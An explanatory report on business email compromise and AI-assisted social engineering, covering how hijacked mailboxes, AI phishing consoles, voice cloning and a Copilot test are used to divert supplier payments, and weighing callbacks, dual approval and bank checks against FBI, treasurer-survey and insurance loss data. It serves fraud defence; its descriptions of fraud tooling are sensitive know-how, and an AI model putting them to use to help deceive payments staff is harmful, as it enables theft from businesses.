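# Which organisational fraud controls still hold against automated AI social engineering

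## How email payment fraud works and what AI adds

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message causes an organisation to pay, or send data to, a criminal. The criminal does not need to break into a bank, because an employee authorised to make payments sends the money to the wrong account through the ordinary system. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put reported BEC losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud. Attempts are common. The Association for Financial Professionals, a membership body for company treasurers, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026 and found that BEC had affected 74% of organisations the year before (AFP, 2026).

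Companies defend themselves mostly with rules about who may approve a payment, who may change a supplier's bank details, and whom to phone before doing either. Some of these rules worked because fraudsters knew little about the company or could not spare the weeks needed to learn more. Automated social engineering is the deception of people using AI software to do the reading, writing, speaking or follow-up that a human fraudster used to do. It lets fraudsters learn about a company with less time and effort.

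### Forged boss, forged supplier, hijacked mailbox

One scenario in U.S. Bank's *BEC*, an undated guide for business customers, involves an invented company but follows real events. Fraudsters impersonate an executive, which the bank calls the most common variant. They use Google and LinkedIn to find out who runs the company and who sends its wire transfers, and learn from social media that the chief executive is on holiday. They register a web domain one letter short of the company's own, then email the controller as the chief executive, asking for that day's wire transfer deadline because a payment must go out at once. The controller hurries to send it. The company requires dual approval, so a second person must approve the payment before it is released. A colleague phones the controller, hears that the order came straight from the chief executive, and approves it too.

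Impersonating a supplier takes less nerve, because suppliers ask for money all the time. *ARToken*, an analysis by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a real case. On 20 April 2026, someone posing as an accounts contact at a Wisconsin contractor emailed the accounts-payable desk of a US life-sciences company, which did business with the contractor, about invoices that "appear to still be outstanding". The email failed all the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it displays, and its link was the first step in an attempt to take over the recipient's Microsoft account.

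An email sent from a hijacked mailbox has no forged address to notice. In U.S. Bank's other scenario, a gang gets into the weakly protected email accounts of a supplier's sales staff, searches them for payment requests and finds an invoice with more orders to follow. The gang then replies within the latest email chain, asking the customer to pay a different bank account. The customer's manager makes no checks because the address is correct. One respondent to the AFP survey reported a real case in which a scammer took over a key vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices. The firm processed them "in the normal way with all approval steps", and the scammer's new bank details were in the system before the treasury team could confirm them.

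The stages after a break-in vary little. In a campaign that Microsoft described in April 2026, the attackers searched their many stolen accounts for people in financial or executive roles, then searched those people's mail for wire details and pending invoices. They also set up inbox rules that redirected or hid messages, which helps keep the mailbox owner from noticing. The next stage is the request, ideally sent just before a real payment falls due. If the payer's staff accept the new details, the money leaves on the normal schedule and goes to a mule account, a bank account used to receive stolen money and pass it on. The account holder is often a third party who was recruited or deceived. In U.S. Bank's scenario, the customer discovers the fraud one day after paying, when the real supplier reports that nothing has arrived, and by then the account is empty. IC3 can alert banks to freeze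 the funds if a case meets its criteria. Of the organisations in the AFP survey that suffered payments fraud of any type in 2025, 30% recovered more than three quarters of what they lost and 20% recovered nothing.

### The controls

Staff training teaches employees to recognise fraudulent messages, often by sending them harmless fakes and seeing who clicks. It works only if something in the message looks wrong.

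The supplier record is the company's stored file on a supplier, including its bank account and contact numbers (accountants call it the vendor master file). A well-run payments team pays the account in the record, even if an invoice shows a different one. The fraudster therefore has to get the record changed, and most other controls are designed to guard that step.

A callback is an outgoing call, made to confirm a request, to a number the company recorded before the request arrived. The number must predate the request because a fraudster can include their own number in the email. One firm in the AFP survey called the number in a fraudulent email and got confirmation from the fraudster. It avoided losing the money only because of a data-entry error, and then because the criminal's account could not accept wires.

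Segregation of duties assigns the authorising, recording, paying and checking of a transaction to different people, so that whoever edits a supplier's bank details cannot also send the money. This makes it hard for one dishonest employee to steal. If an honest employee believes a false email, the split helps only if the next person in the chain checks the request against something other than that email.

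Sign-off limits send payments above a set sum to a senior manager, often alongside dual approval. They focus attention on the payments that would cause the largest losses if fraudulent, but an attacker who learns the threshold can keep requests below it.

In a payee-name check, the payer's bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the payment goes through. The company's staff play little part in the check, and the account name comes from the receiving bank's records.

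A payment hold is a deliberate delay, such as a few days between a change of bank details and the first payment to the new account. During the delay, the fraud may be discovered because the real supplier writes about something else or a bank flags the account.

These controls are common. In the AFP survey, 96% of organisations trained their staff against fraudulent email, 94% verified transfer requests by calling a number from official records, and 94% required senior sign-off above a threshold. These figures come from treasurers describing their own firms' policies, and staff may not call back every time, especially when they are busy.

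### A $180,000 invoice

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $180,000 on a genuine invoice for goods that have already arrived. A week before the due date, it receives an email from the supplier's real mailbox, in the thread where the two firms agreed the order. The sender quotes the invoice number and asks for payment to a new account. The sender is a fraudster, and the supplier's account manager doesn't know about the email.

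Many firms would run a three-way match here, comparing the purchase order, the proof of delivery and the invoice before paying. All three documents are real and agree, and only the account number is false, so the payment passes.

The person behind the email is a fully informed attacker, meaning one who has read all the correspondence between the manufacturer and the supplier but does not control their phones, bank logins or paper records. He knows the invoice numbers and amounts, the dates on which the manufacturer usually pays, and how the two contacts write to each other, including their jokes and sign-offs. He knows who approves payments, either from the copy line or from a remark that a payment is waiting for somebody's signature. If the supplier has changed banks before, he has seen what proof the manufacturer asked for. He also has any passcode agreed by email and any scanned letterhead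 in the correspondence.

An attacker who can read the mail sees the supplier's phone number at the bottom of every message, but he cannot answer that phone. He also cannot log in to the manufacturer's bank, and he has no account in the supplier's legal name, so the $180,000 has to go to an account held in someone else's name. He might gain any of these abilities by other means, but with extra effort and risk.

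Records kept outside the mailbox are out of an attacker's reach only if the stolen login does not open them. ARToken, the criminal control panel that Cisco Talos analysed, lets its users read a victim's mail and open, upload and download files in the victim's SharePoint and OneDrive folders. If the attacker has hijacked the manufacturer's account instead of the supplier's, and the manufacturer keeps its list of callback numbers in a shared spreadsheet, the attacker can read the list and perhaps edit it.

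### What AI changes

In U.S. Bank's fictional example, the gang reads the supplier's mail by hand and the fraud still succeeds, so the $180,000 email was possible without AI. AI makes such emails cheaper to produce and lets one criminal work through more mailboxes and in more languages. It can also clone voices and keep a correspondence going indefinitely, though the evidence for these uses is thinner.

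The best evidence of how AI affects the effort and scale of these attacks comes from the criminals' own tools. *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service* (Pieterse, 2026) describes how staff at the security firm Eye Security, while investigating an incident, traced a fraudulent login to a website posing as a legitimate software service. Behind the site was a console for managing stolen Microsoft accounts. Its AI component summarises a stolen mailbox, listing invoices, purchase orders and contracts, the sums owed to and by the victim, and the victim's steps for approving a payment. The console then watches for new mail about payments or urgent deadlines and alerts the operator. Pieterse found no new technique in it, but one operator could do to dozens of victims what used to take a skilled attacker's full attention. A second kit Pieterse found had no AI functions and relied on keyword searches, though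 AI had apparently written much of its code.

A rival service, EvilTokens, goes further. It used Meta's Llama models to score each mailbox for financial exposure and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate mail, and produced three tailored fraud scenarios per mailbox, according to an analysis by the security firm Sekoia that Cisco Talos summarises. Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* adds that operators can search all their stolen mailboxes at once for phrases such as "wire transfer". The service costs $1,500 to join and $500 a month, so the first year costs $7,500, about 4% of the $180,000 invoice, excluding mule accounts. Similar features appear elsewhere. The contents of Atos' *Prompt to Phish* (2026) include a watchlist for promising conversations and a section on the BEC scenarios that a platform's email tools enable.

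None of this requires an advanced model. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the console that Pieterse examined can run its AI on the operator's own machine, where no provider can cut it off. Stronger safeguards on the leading commercial models would probably not remove this capability.

Pieterse had no account on the service he examined, and Cisco Talos worked largely from code that the ARToken panel sent to any visitor's browser. Their reports show what criminals have built and rented out, and that real break-ins were traced back to it, but neither describes a particular payment that was diverted because an AI had summarised the mailbox.

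Microsoft's April report gives more direct evidence of how criminals use AI. It found attackers using generative AI to write lures that fit the victim's role, such as requests for proposals, invoices or manufacturing workflows, and automated tools to pick out the finance staff among the people who fell for them. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents. Huntress took this as a sign of AI personalisation, which is plausible, although a script that swaps words could also produce unique messages.

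Scale alone does not prove that a campaign used AI. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes how one operator reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours on 1 June 2026. Microsoft attributes this to scripts and a bulk-mail service and does not mention AI. Some of the messages asked for an ageing report, which lists the customers who owe a company money and how late they are. That report contains much of what a thief would look for in a stolen mailbox.

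In a test described in *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), staff at the security company Barracuda simulated a thief who had broken into a chief executive's mailbox. They asked Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which could read everything the executive could, about pending transfers. It found a $247,500 wire awaiting final approval, then drafted a note to the finance team, in the executive's style, asking for a change of recipient account. No criminal is on record as having done this. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026), the researchers said the assistant gives a thief no new access and only speeds up the use of what he has. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) showed that a model can write a tailored message without access to the target's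 mail, using about ten public Instagram posts, though the researchers sent none of the messages to their subjects.

There is little evidence on voice impersonation in payment fraud. In the AFP survey, 7% of organisations that had experienced payments fraud reported a deepfake attempt, but that category also includes ordinary phone scams. Malicious calls over Microsoft Teams had risen to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. However, the callers mostly posed as the IT help desk, and Microsoft found hardly any impersonation of executives or finance staff on Teams.

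AI's ability to keep up a long deception is better documented in dating scams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran a network of deceptive dating apps on the company's Claude models. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio still hired real people for live video calls. Payment fraud is different, but a payments clerk expects far less conversation than a dating-app user, so a few weeks of polite emails about a delivery would probably be no harder to automate.

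Most BEC is still much cruder than the $180,000 email. In the second quarter of 2026, between 87% and 92% of the first-contact messages that Microsoft detected were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and by June fake invoice requests had fallen below 0.4% of the total. These figures cover only opening messages, not what the fraudster wrote once somebody answered. They probably also undercount fraud sent from hijacked mailboxes, because filters are least likely to flag a reply from a supplier's real account in a real thread. In the AFP survey, 39% of organisations had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted.

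## Three views on which controls can be trusted

Most people who work on payment fraud accept that a good enough email will eventually fool someone in the payments team, but they disagree about what should stop the money after that. Many auditors and treasurers trust the procedures companies already have, and blame losses on staff who skip them. Many security researchers think a check is failing if it ends with a person judging a message, a voice or a face, and want approval to depend on keys, devices and records instead. Payment regulators tend to assume that fraudsters will keep deceiving companies, so they look to banks to check where the money is going and, in some countries, to bear part of the loss. A lot of advice mixes these positions.

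### Trust the procedure

The best support for procedure comes from an investigation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reported on in October 2018. Nine public companies had lost nearly $100 million in total to BEC, according to a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018). Each lost at least $1 million, and one lost more than $45 million. On paper, the companies set levels of authority for payment requests, required managers to approve outgoing wires and had rules for verifying changes to supplier data. In several cases staff misunderstood these rules or did not follow them. Some took the rules to mean that an email alone could justify a large wire or a new account number in the supplier record.

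Auditors in Ohio found much the same thing on a smaller scale. Highland County sent $450,120 to a fraudster in two payments after accepting new payment details. According to the Ohio Auditor of State, the county had taken none of the steps the state recommends for verifying such a change.

If most losses come from skipped steps, the remedy is to follow them, which is cheap and works even against better forgeries. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, makes this point in AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), which concludes that "procedure, not perception, has become the best defense". Grammar and spelling mistakes used to give fraudsters away, but now anyone can have a chatbot clean up a draft. Calling a number already on file works as well against a perfect email as against a clumsy one, because the clerk doesn't have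 to judge the email.

The FBI gives similar advice. *Business Email Compromise* (2024) tells businesses to verify changes of account information through a second channel, and a 2025 FBI warning about AI-generated voice messages tells people to find the caller's number independently and call it. Keith Faber, Ohio's state auditor, is stricter. "Never accept a bank transfer request by email or phone call," he told local officials, according to the Marietta Times (2023), even from someone you know. If a paving contractor wants its money sent elsewhere, Faber would have the contractor come in with the county engineer, who should bring his employee ID, a process Faber conceded sounds like a big hassle.

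The evidence for this view is limited because the fraudsters were not very skilled. Shearman & Sterling describe the SEC cases as relatively unsophisticated, and many of the emails from supposed executives contained grammatical errors or insisted on secrecy. The cases show that ordinary procedure, properly followed, would probably have stopped careless criminals, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop a fully informed attacker.

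"Follow the procedure" also helps only if the procedure requires evidence from somewhere other than the email. The firm in the AFP survey that paid fake invoices from a supplier's hijacked mailbox had put them through every approval step. People who recommend procedure also keep advising readers to rely on spotting what looks wrong. The AFP article ends under the heading "Human judgment is your best defense", and one of its experts suggests noticing that your boss appears to be in a snowy chateau in midsummer. The FBI's 2025 warning lists visual giveaways, such as distorted hands, but acknowledges that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

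The same expert, former treasurer Sumit Advani, said that after a company received a deepfaked wire request over Slack, it began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details on a recorded video call. The AFP lists such recordings alongside calls to known numbers, as if the two were equally hard to fake. Security researchers consider them very different, because AI can now forge the face and voice that a recording captures.

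### Stop asking people to judge

*Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay by the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath, criticises a campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds before they click. They argue that a pause does not help someone who cannot tell a real message from a false one. Cory Doctorow and Troy Hunt, who know a great deal about online scams, had recently fallen for phishing messages that reached them at the wrong moment. Large organisations are worse off, because training can raise the average employee's skill but an attacker needs to fool only the least careful one. Schneier and Vishwanath write "Stop trying to fix the user" and blame systems that ordinary people cannot use safely.

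The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view of links in emails. In a passage reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Phishing Defenses*, it points out that staff have to click on unfamiliar links to do their work, and that "being able to spot a phish is not their job". Infosecurity Magazine reported that the agency puts technical measures first but still wants users to learn what suspicious links look like, partly so that they report them.

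Several recent papers extend the argument from emails to voices. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the research, people can no longer reliably tell real content from synthetic without help, and cloned speech has weakened the telephone as a second proof of identity. *SENTRY* (2026) describes the human in the loop as "not a dependable line of defence" and proposes software in the phone network that checks calls for signs of a synthetic voice. The software is faster than a human judge, but the decision still depends on how the caller sounds.

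The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone furthest in removing such judgements. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for logging in to government systems, and their chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines a login method as phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". A security key, a small device that a user plugs in or taps, can meet this test. When the user registers it with a website, the key ties a secret to that site's web address. However persuasive an email is in luring the user to a look-alike site, the key has no secret that works there, because the address is different. A six-digit code fails because the user can type it into the false site and the criminal can pass it on to the real one.

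NIST's other rules follow the same logic. Systems may not identify people by voice or use email as the second channel for a login. They may use the ordinary telephone network only with restrictions, and must treat a change to someone's registered phone number as the registration of a new device.

These rules cover logins, but payments are a different problem. In the $180,000 example, the manufacturer's clerk could log in to the bank with a security key and still pay the fraudster, because the key would prove only who he was, not whether he had been deceived. For a key to help, the supplier would need to hold it, for instance to log in to a portal where only the supplier can change its bank details. A fraudster who had only read the mail could not do that. But a supplier with 200 customers might need 200 such logins, and when a key is lost, someone has to judge whether the person asking for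 a replacement is really the supplier, which is the kind of judgement the key was meant to remove.

Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, offers a version that fits payments more easily. He argues that companies should treat every voice and face as possibly fake until a separate channel confirms the request, such as a call to a pre-registered number. An attacker would then have to control two channels at once. This is the callback that the AFP recommends, but Xavier's reasoning changes what counts as proof. The only evidence is that the call reached a number the company had already recorded. If the supplier's account manager is out and someone returns the call from another line, a clerk who goes by the familiar voice would be satisfied, but on Xavier's argument the request is still unconfirmed.

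### Let the banks catch it

Nacha, which runs the US network for ordinary bank-to-bank transfers (ACH), used to worry mainly about criminals pulling money out of accounts with unauthorised debits. Nacha (2026) says the larger threat now is fraud that leads account holders to send the money themselves. Under new rules, which have applied to every participant except consumers since June 2026, it asks businesses and banks to look for payments made under "false pretenses", a term that includes BEC. The rules also give the receiving bank a defined part in this search for the first time.

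The receiving bank has evidence that the attacker's messages don't affect. In the $180,000 example, the manufacturer sees an email, an invoice and an account number. The bank that holds the account knows when the customer opened it and what usually passes through it, and it can notice a large company payment landing in a personal account. Nacha suggests that banks look for such signs. Reading every message between the two firms does not help the fraudster disguise the account's age.

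A separate proposal is to make banks share the loss. A bank that opens accounts for money mules loses little when a manufacturer pays one of them. If it had to refund part of the money, it would have a reason to check its customers more carefully. In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund consumers and the smallest businesses tricked into sending money to fraudsters, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The manufacturer in the example would almost certainly be too large to qualify. The EU has put more weight on checking, and since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to offer a payee-name check on euro transfers.

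The American rules adopt only the monitoring. They don't change who is liable, and they let banks monitor payments after they have gone through, when the money may already have left the account. They also don't cover wires, which the AFP survey found were the most common payment method in email fraud in 2025, at 49% compared with 31% for ACH credits.

Two objections to refunding companies are that it could make them careless and that they can insure themselves, which consumers mostly cannot. Highland County recovered $184,074 through the bank and $263,547 from its insurer, so it lost only its $2,500 deductible even without a refund rule. Ohio can be harsher on individuals. After a redirected payment in the village of Shawnee Hills, the Ohio Auditor of State held the village's fiscal officer liable for the money, jointly with her bonding company and the holder of the fraudulent account. That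 gives officials a strong reason to follow procedure, but it also places the loss on a person whom Schneier and Vishwanath would probably not blame.

### What the attacker must lack

The name of a control is a poor guide to its strength. The firm that rang the number in a fraudulent email did make a callback, but to a number the attacker had supplied. It is more useful to identify what the attacker must not know, have time for, or control if the control is to work. These conditions fall into four groups.

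| What the control relies on | Examples | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Odd wording as a warning sign; personal questions; three-way match; sign-off limits | He does not know how the sender writes, what the firms have ordered or where the limits lie |
| Haste | Urgency as a warning sign; payment holds | He needs the money before the truth can come out |
| A second person's independence | Dual approval; segregation of duties | He has not persuaded the second person as well, whether directly or through the first |
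| A channel or record he does not hold | Callback; security keys; payee-name check | He cannot answer the recorded phone, use the key or receive money in an account under the supplier's name |

An assumption that fails against a fully informed attacker may still hold for most criminals. Odd wording is still a useful warning sign when the attacker writes badly, and much business email compromise still begins with a generic message.

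A control's group can also depend on how a company runs it. In the AFP survey, 42% of organisations used passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire. A code agreed by phone belongs in the same group as the callback, while one agreed by email belongs with the controls that rely on the attacker's ignorance. The AFP's wording excludes codes contained in an email, but a busy supplier may not remember that.

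Dual approval needs similar care. It works best against fraud by colleagues, but Faber told the Ohio officials that cyber fraud was now costing more. An honest clerk who has been deceived can mislead the second approver, as the controller did in U.S. Bank's example. People also approve things without checking them. NIST no longer accepts a login method in which users compare two codes and tap to approve, because some users approved without comparing the codes, or approved one of a stream of requests to make them stop.

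Urgency has long been a standard warning sign. An older FBI page, also called *Business Email Compromise*, advises special caution when someone presses for quick action. But the sender of the $180,000 email wrote a week before the due date and did not ask for quick action.

Five disagreements remain, and evidence bears on each of them:

1. **Can people, or software, still recognise a false request?** Some banks think staff can. BNY's *AI and Payments Fraud* calls training employees to spot deepfakes "the first line of defense". Schneier and Vishwanath would not build on that, and the researchers behind detection software hope that machines will do better.
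2. **Does a second approver add an independent check?** Shearman & Sterling advise companies to require two authorisations for every supplier payment. If both approvers rely on the same email, the rule may add little except delay.
3. **Does a check outside email still prove who is asking?** Almost everyone recommends one. They differ over whether a familiar voice or face counts for anything, and over how carefully a company must guard the list of numbers.
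4. **Does the bank's check of the payee's name catch what the company missed?** Anyone who expects companies to go on being fooled needs the answer to be yes, at least for payments to a stranger's account.
5. **Does delay help when the attacker can wait?** The AFP advises companies to set standard payment times, on the ground that extra time can help prevent fraud, while conceding that time can also work in the fraudster's favour. Software that writes his emails makes waiting cheap for him.

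## How much AI-assisted fraud the loss records show

Reported losses from business email compromise have grown slowly since 2023, and very few victims mention AI. If AI had already made payment fraud much more profitable, reported losses should be much larger. The evidence comes from complaints to the FBI, a survey of treasurers and insurers' claims files. Each covers a different set of victims, and none was designed to detect AI use, so they could miss a lot of it.

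### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists three years of BEC complaints and losses. The last column divides the losses by the complaints.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |
| 2025, complaints mentioning AI | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |

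From 2023 to 2025, BEC complaints rose by 15% and BEC losses by 3%, without adjusting for inflation. Losses from all crimes reported to IC3 rose much faster, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion, and investment fraud accounted for nearly half of that increase. BEC's share of total losses fell from about 24% to 15%.

In those years chatbots became ordinary office tools and anyone could use one to write a fluent email, but fluent emails alone do not seem to have caused a surge in reported losses. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to losses from consoles that read a whole stolen mailbox, because Pieterse and Cisco Talos only described those in 2026.

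The falling average is hard to interpret. It would fall if cheaper attacks made smaller companies worth targeting, but also if small victims became more willing to complain. People can also file complaints without having lost money. Some victims are not organisations. The FBI's BEC cases include home buyers who wired more than $449,000 in August 2025 after an email impersonated their attorneys.

An AFP article of July 2026 overstated annual BEC losses tenfold, putting them at roughly $30 billion and crediting the number to the FBI. An FBI brochure confirms that the figure is too high.

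The 135 complaints that mention AI make up about 0.5% of BEC complaints and 1% of BEC losses. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI, so the label depends mostly on what the victim noticed. In investment fraud, where criminals use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives, 7% of losses carry the label. A BEC victim usually sees only an email. If software had read the supplier's mailbox, picked out the $180,000 invoice and written the request to change the account, the manufacturer's clerk could not have known.

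The FBI makes a similar point about investment fraud, where victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses to AI. It concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap does not prove this, since some of those frauds presumably used no AI, but the conclusion is plausible and applies even more to BEC.

The $30.3 million is therefore probably an underestimate. A few of the 135 complaints may not belong there, because a victim can blame a chatbot for an email that a person wrote, but the omissions are probably much larger. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI. The other 8,900 or so, with losses of about $95 million, are not listed under any type, and some may be BEC.

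The average loss of $224,000 in the AI complaints does not establish that AI makes fraud costlier, because there are only 135 complaints and a couple of very large losses could produce the whole difference from BEC as a whole. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon reported a BEC loss of more than $6 million, and the FBI does not mention AI in its account of the case. If two of the 135 losses were $6 million each, the other 133 would average about $137,000, close to the figure for all BEC. The FBI publishes no medians or individual amounts that would show whether a few large losses raised the average.

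Companies that lose a lot are also more likely to pay for an investigation, and so more likely to find out that AI was involved. In other crimes, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average than victims overall. The averages were about $34,000 and $45,000 in tech-support scams, and about $30,000 and $40,000 in romance scams.

### What treasurers report

The AFP survey of January 2026 includes companies that may never have complained to the FBI. Its 465 respondents were treasurers, cash managers and similar staff, and 59% of them worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The survey includes few small firms, which often have no treasurer.

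The survey's headline figure, that business email compromise (BEC) affected 74% of organisations in 2025, probably overstates how common BEC is. The chart behind it covers only the 76% of respondents that had experienced attempted or successful payments fraud, so BEC affected about 56% of the whole sample. A separate question about the sources of fraud put BEC at 70% of the same group, or 53% of the whole sample. On either measure, more than half of the organisations surveyed had been targets within a year.

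The 39% of organisations that had received intercepted emails are more telling about the fully informed attacker, because someone had gained access to a real correspondence at the respondent's firm or a business partner's. The AFP does not report how much the intruders had read or how many of these cases ended in a payment, so the figure measures exposure, not how often the attack worked.

Treasurers are less sure how often they encounter AI in fraud. Among fraud-hit organisations, 7% reported a deepfake attempt, with 5% of those with revenue below $1 billion and 8% of larger ones doing so. The AFP's July article gave a stricter count, in which 6% of respondents had confirmed a deepfake incident and 40% were unsure whether they had experienced one. Even if everyone who answered "no" was right, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

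The survey also asked which controls organisations use against BEC and how well those controls work. The table gives all the answers in per cent. A dash means nobody, or almost nobody, chose that rating.

| Control | Adopted | Very effective | Effective | Somewhat effective | Not very effective | Very ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contacts | 96 | 58 | 33 | 8 | 1 | – |
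| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96 | 42 | 42 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Callback to an authorised contact, using a number from official records | 94 | 63 | 31 | 6 | – | – |
| Senior sign-off above a threshold | 94 | 52 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Ban on starting payments from emails or similar messages | 91 | 53 | 35 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra training or reprimands for staff who repeatedly fail tests | 84 | 36 | 42 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
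| Passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire | 42 | 52 | 26 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Dismissal of staff who repeatedly fail tests | 35 | 29 | 32 | 24 | 9 | 6 |

Treasurers rate callbacks highest. They rate near the bottom the controls that depend on employees spotting bad emails, even though almost every organisation trains its staff to do so. These ratings fit the advice to rely on procedures rather than on people's ability to spot fraud.

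These ratings are opinions, and the survey did not measure the effect of any control. A treasurer whose firm has lost nothing may credit the callback rule even though no skilled attacker has tested it. After a loss, the treasurer may not know which step failed, and an employee who skipped a call has a reason not to mention it.

Even better survey questions would not show whether the main controls reduce losses, because nearly every organisation has adopted them. If 94% of 465 organisations make callbacks, only about 28 do not, which is too few for a useful comparison of losses. Passcodes and dismissals are the only controls in the table with large groups of non-users, and the AFP's published highlights do not compare the losses of users and non-users for either.

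Adopting controls on paper does not prevent all losses. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud, 66% of larger ones and 48% of smaller ones lost money. But these figures cover every type of payments fraud, including forged cheques, which a callback to a supplier would not stop, so they do not show that callbacks failed.

Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Among organisations hit by email fraud, the share reporting that criminals had used ACH credits fell from 50% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, and the share reporting wires fell from 63% to 49%. Criminals may have changed their methods that quickly, but a change in who answered the survey could explain part of the drop.

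### Insurance claims

Insurers see fewer cases than the FBI, but they check losses before paying claims. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years, mostly at companies with revenue below $500 million. Financial fraud, which includes diverted invoices and wires, made up about 30% of its claims in 2025, and 82% of those frauds began with an email. The average amount stolen rose from $199,000 in 2023 to $245,000 in 2024 and $285,000 in 2025. The largest single theft was $9.65 million.

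Most of the rise in At-Bay's rate of fraud claims since 2021 happened in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Taking the 2021 rate as 100, the rate was 140 in 2022, 155 in 2023, 156 in 2024 and 158 in 2025. It has hardly moved since 2023, when generative AI tools spread. At-Bay links the continued growth in the number of frauds to generative AI, which it argues helps more criminals write convincing messages in more languages, but its figures do not fit this explanation well.

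The growth in the amounts stolen fits AI use better. At-Bay interprets it as a sign that criminals have become better at choosing valuable targets, and software that ranks stolen mailboxes by money owed would help them do that. Larger invoices or a change in At-Bay's customers could equally explain the growth. At-Bay's average amount stolen is also moving in the opposite direction from the FBI's average. Both trends can be correct because At-Bay's figures cover insured companies and the FBI's cover anyone who complains, but neither trend can represent payment fraud in general.

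The headline findings of Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 policyholders in several countries, do not separate cases that involved AI. Coalition counts compromised business email and transfer theft as separate kinds of claim. Together they made up 58% of its claims in 2025, and compromised email alone made up 31%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). Of the transfer thefts, 52% began with compromised email, with an average loss of £83,000, or about $112,000. Coalition attributes 71% of transfer thefts directly to social engineering.

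Resilience insures larger companies, with average annual revenue of about $2 billion. According to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), the share of Resilience's losses that began when someone believed a false message, voice or request rose from 17.7% in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% in the first half of 2026. Extortion accounted for 73% of losses in the latest period, so most of the 85.3% must be extortion cases that began with a deceived employee, not payment fraud.

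Transfer fraud's share of Resilience's losses roughly tripled, from 2.9% to 9.2%. Its share of claims rose from 4.8% to a peak of 11.3% in early 2025, then fell back to 4.7%. Resilience concludes that each incident is becoming much more expensive. But a share can grow because everything else shrinks, and its other figures suggest that this happened:

- In the first half of 2024 Resilience had 49.6 claims of all kinds per 100 policies. Of these, 6.3% led to a loss, averaging $846,000. That makes about $2.6 million per 100 policies, and transfer fraud's 2.9% comes to about $77,000.
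- In the first half of 2026 it had 45.9 claims per 100 policies. Of these, 3.4% led to a loss, averaging $470,000. That makes about $730,000 per 100 policies, and transfer fraud's 9.2% comes to about $67,000.

By this rough calculation, transfer fraud cost Resilience's customers about the same per policy in both periods. Losses that began at a vendor, which were 81.5% of the total in early 2024, fell sharply. The tripled share is therefore not evidence that transfer fraud losses increased, though a real increase may still appear, because the 2026 figure will probably rise as recent claims mature.

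Judson Dressler, who heads Resilience's risk operations centre, told CFO Dive (2026) that criminals were using AI for research and voice cloning to win fewer but much larger transfers, though he called this evidence anecdotal. In one case Resilience describes, the chief financial officer of a small financial services firm joined an audio-only Teams meeting and heard what seemed to be the chief executive and a well-known attorney discussing an urgent acquisition. Both voices were AI clones made from hours of public recordings. The officer wired the money, and Resilience recovered all of it through the banks.

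Resilience nevertheless reports that it can attribute no losses in its portfolio to AI. The recovery may explain the apparent contradiction, because a theft that the banks reverse leaves little or no loss to record. Resilience also reports no losses from "AI-specific attack vectors", but this narrower category covers things like tricking a company's own AI system. An email that a chatbot wrote for a human fraudster would fall under social engineering, and the report has no separate figure for such emails.

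Evidence from outside the United States is thin. Coalition has customers in five countries but combines them in its headline findings. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives separate figures for Europe and the UK and for Australia and New Zealand, but those figures combine payment fraud with ransomware and data breaches. The FBI received 4,106 complaints from the UK in 2025 but does not break down foreign complaints by type of crime. Banks in the euro area and the UK work under different rules from American banks, so the American totals may be a poor guide to losses there.

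### Which controls the victims had followed

None of these records shows which payment controls each victim company had and whether staff followed them. The FBI breaks its complaints down by type of crime, age, state and payment method. The AFP asks organisations about their controls and their losses, but its published highlights do not connect the two.

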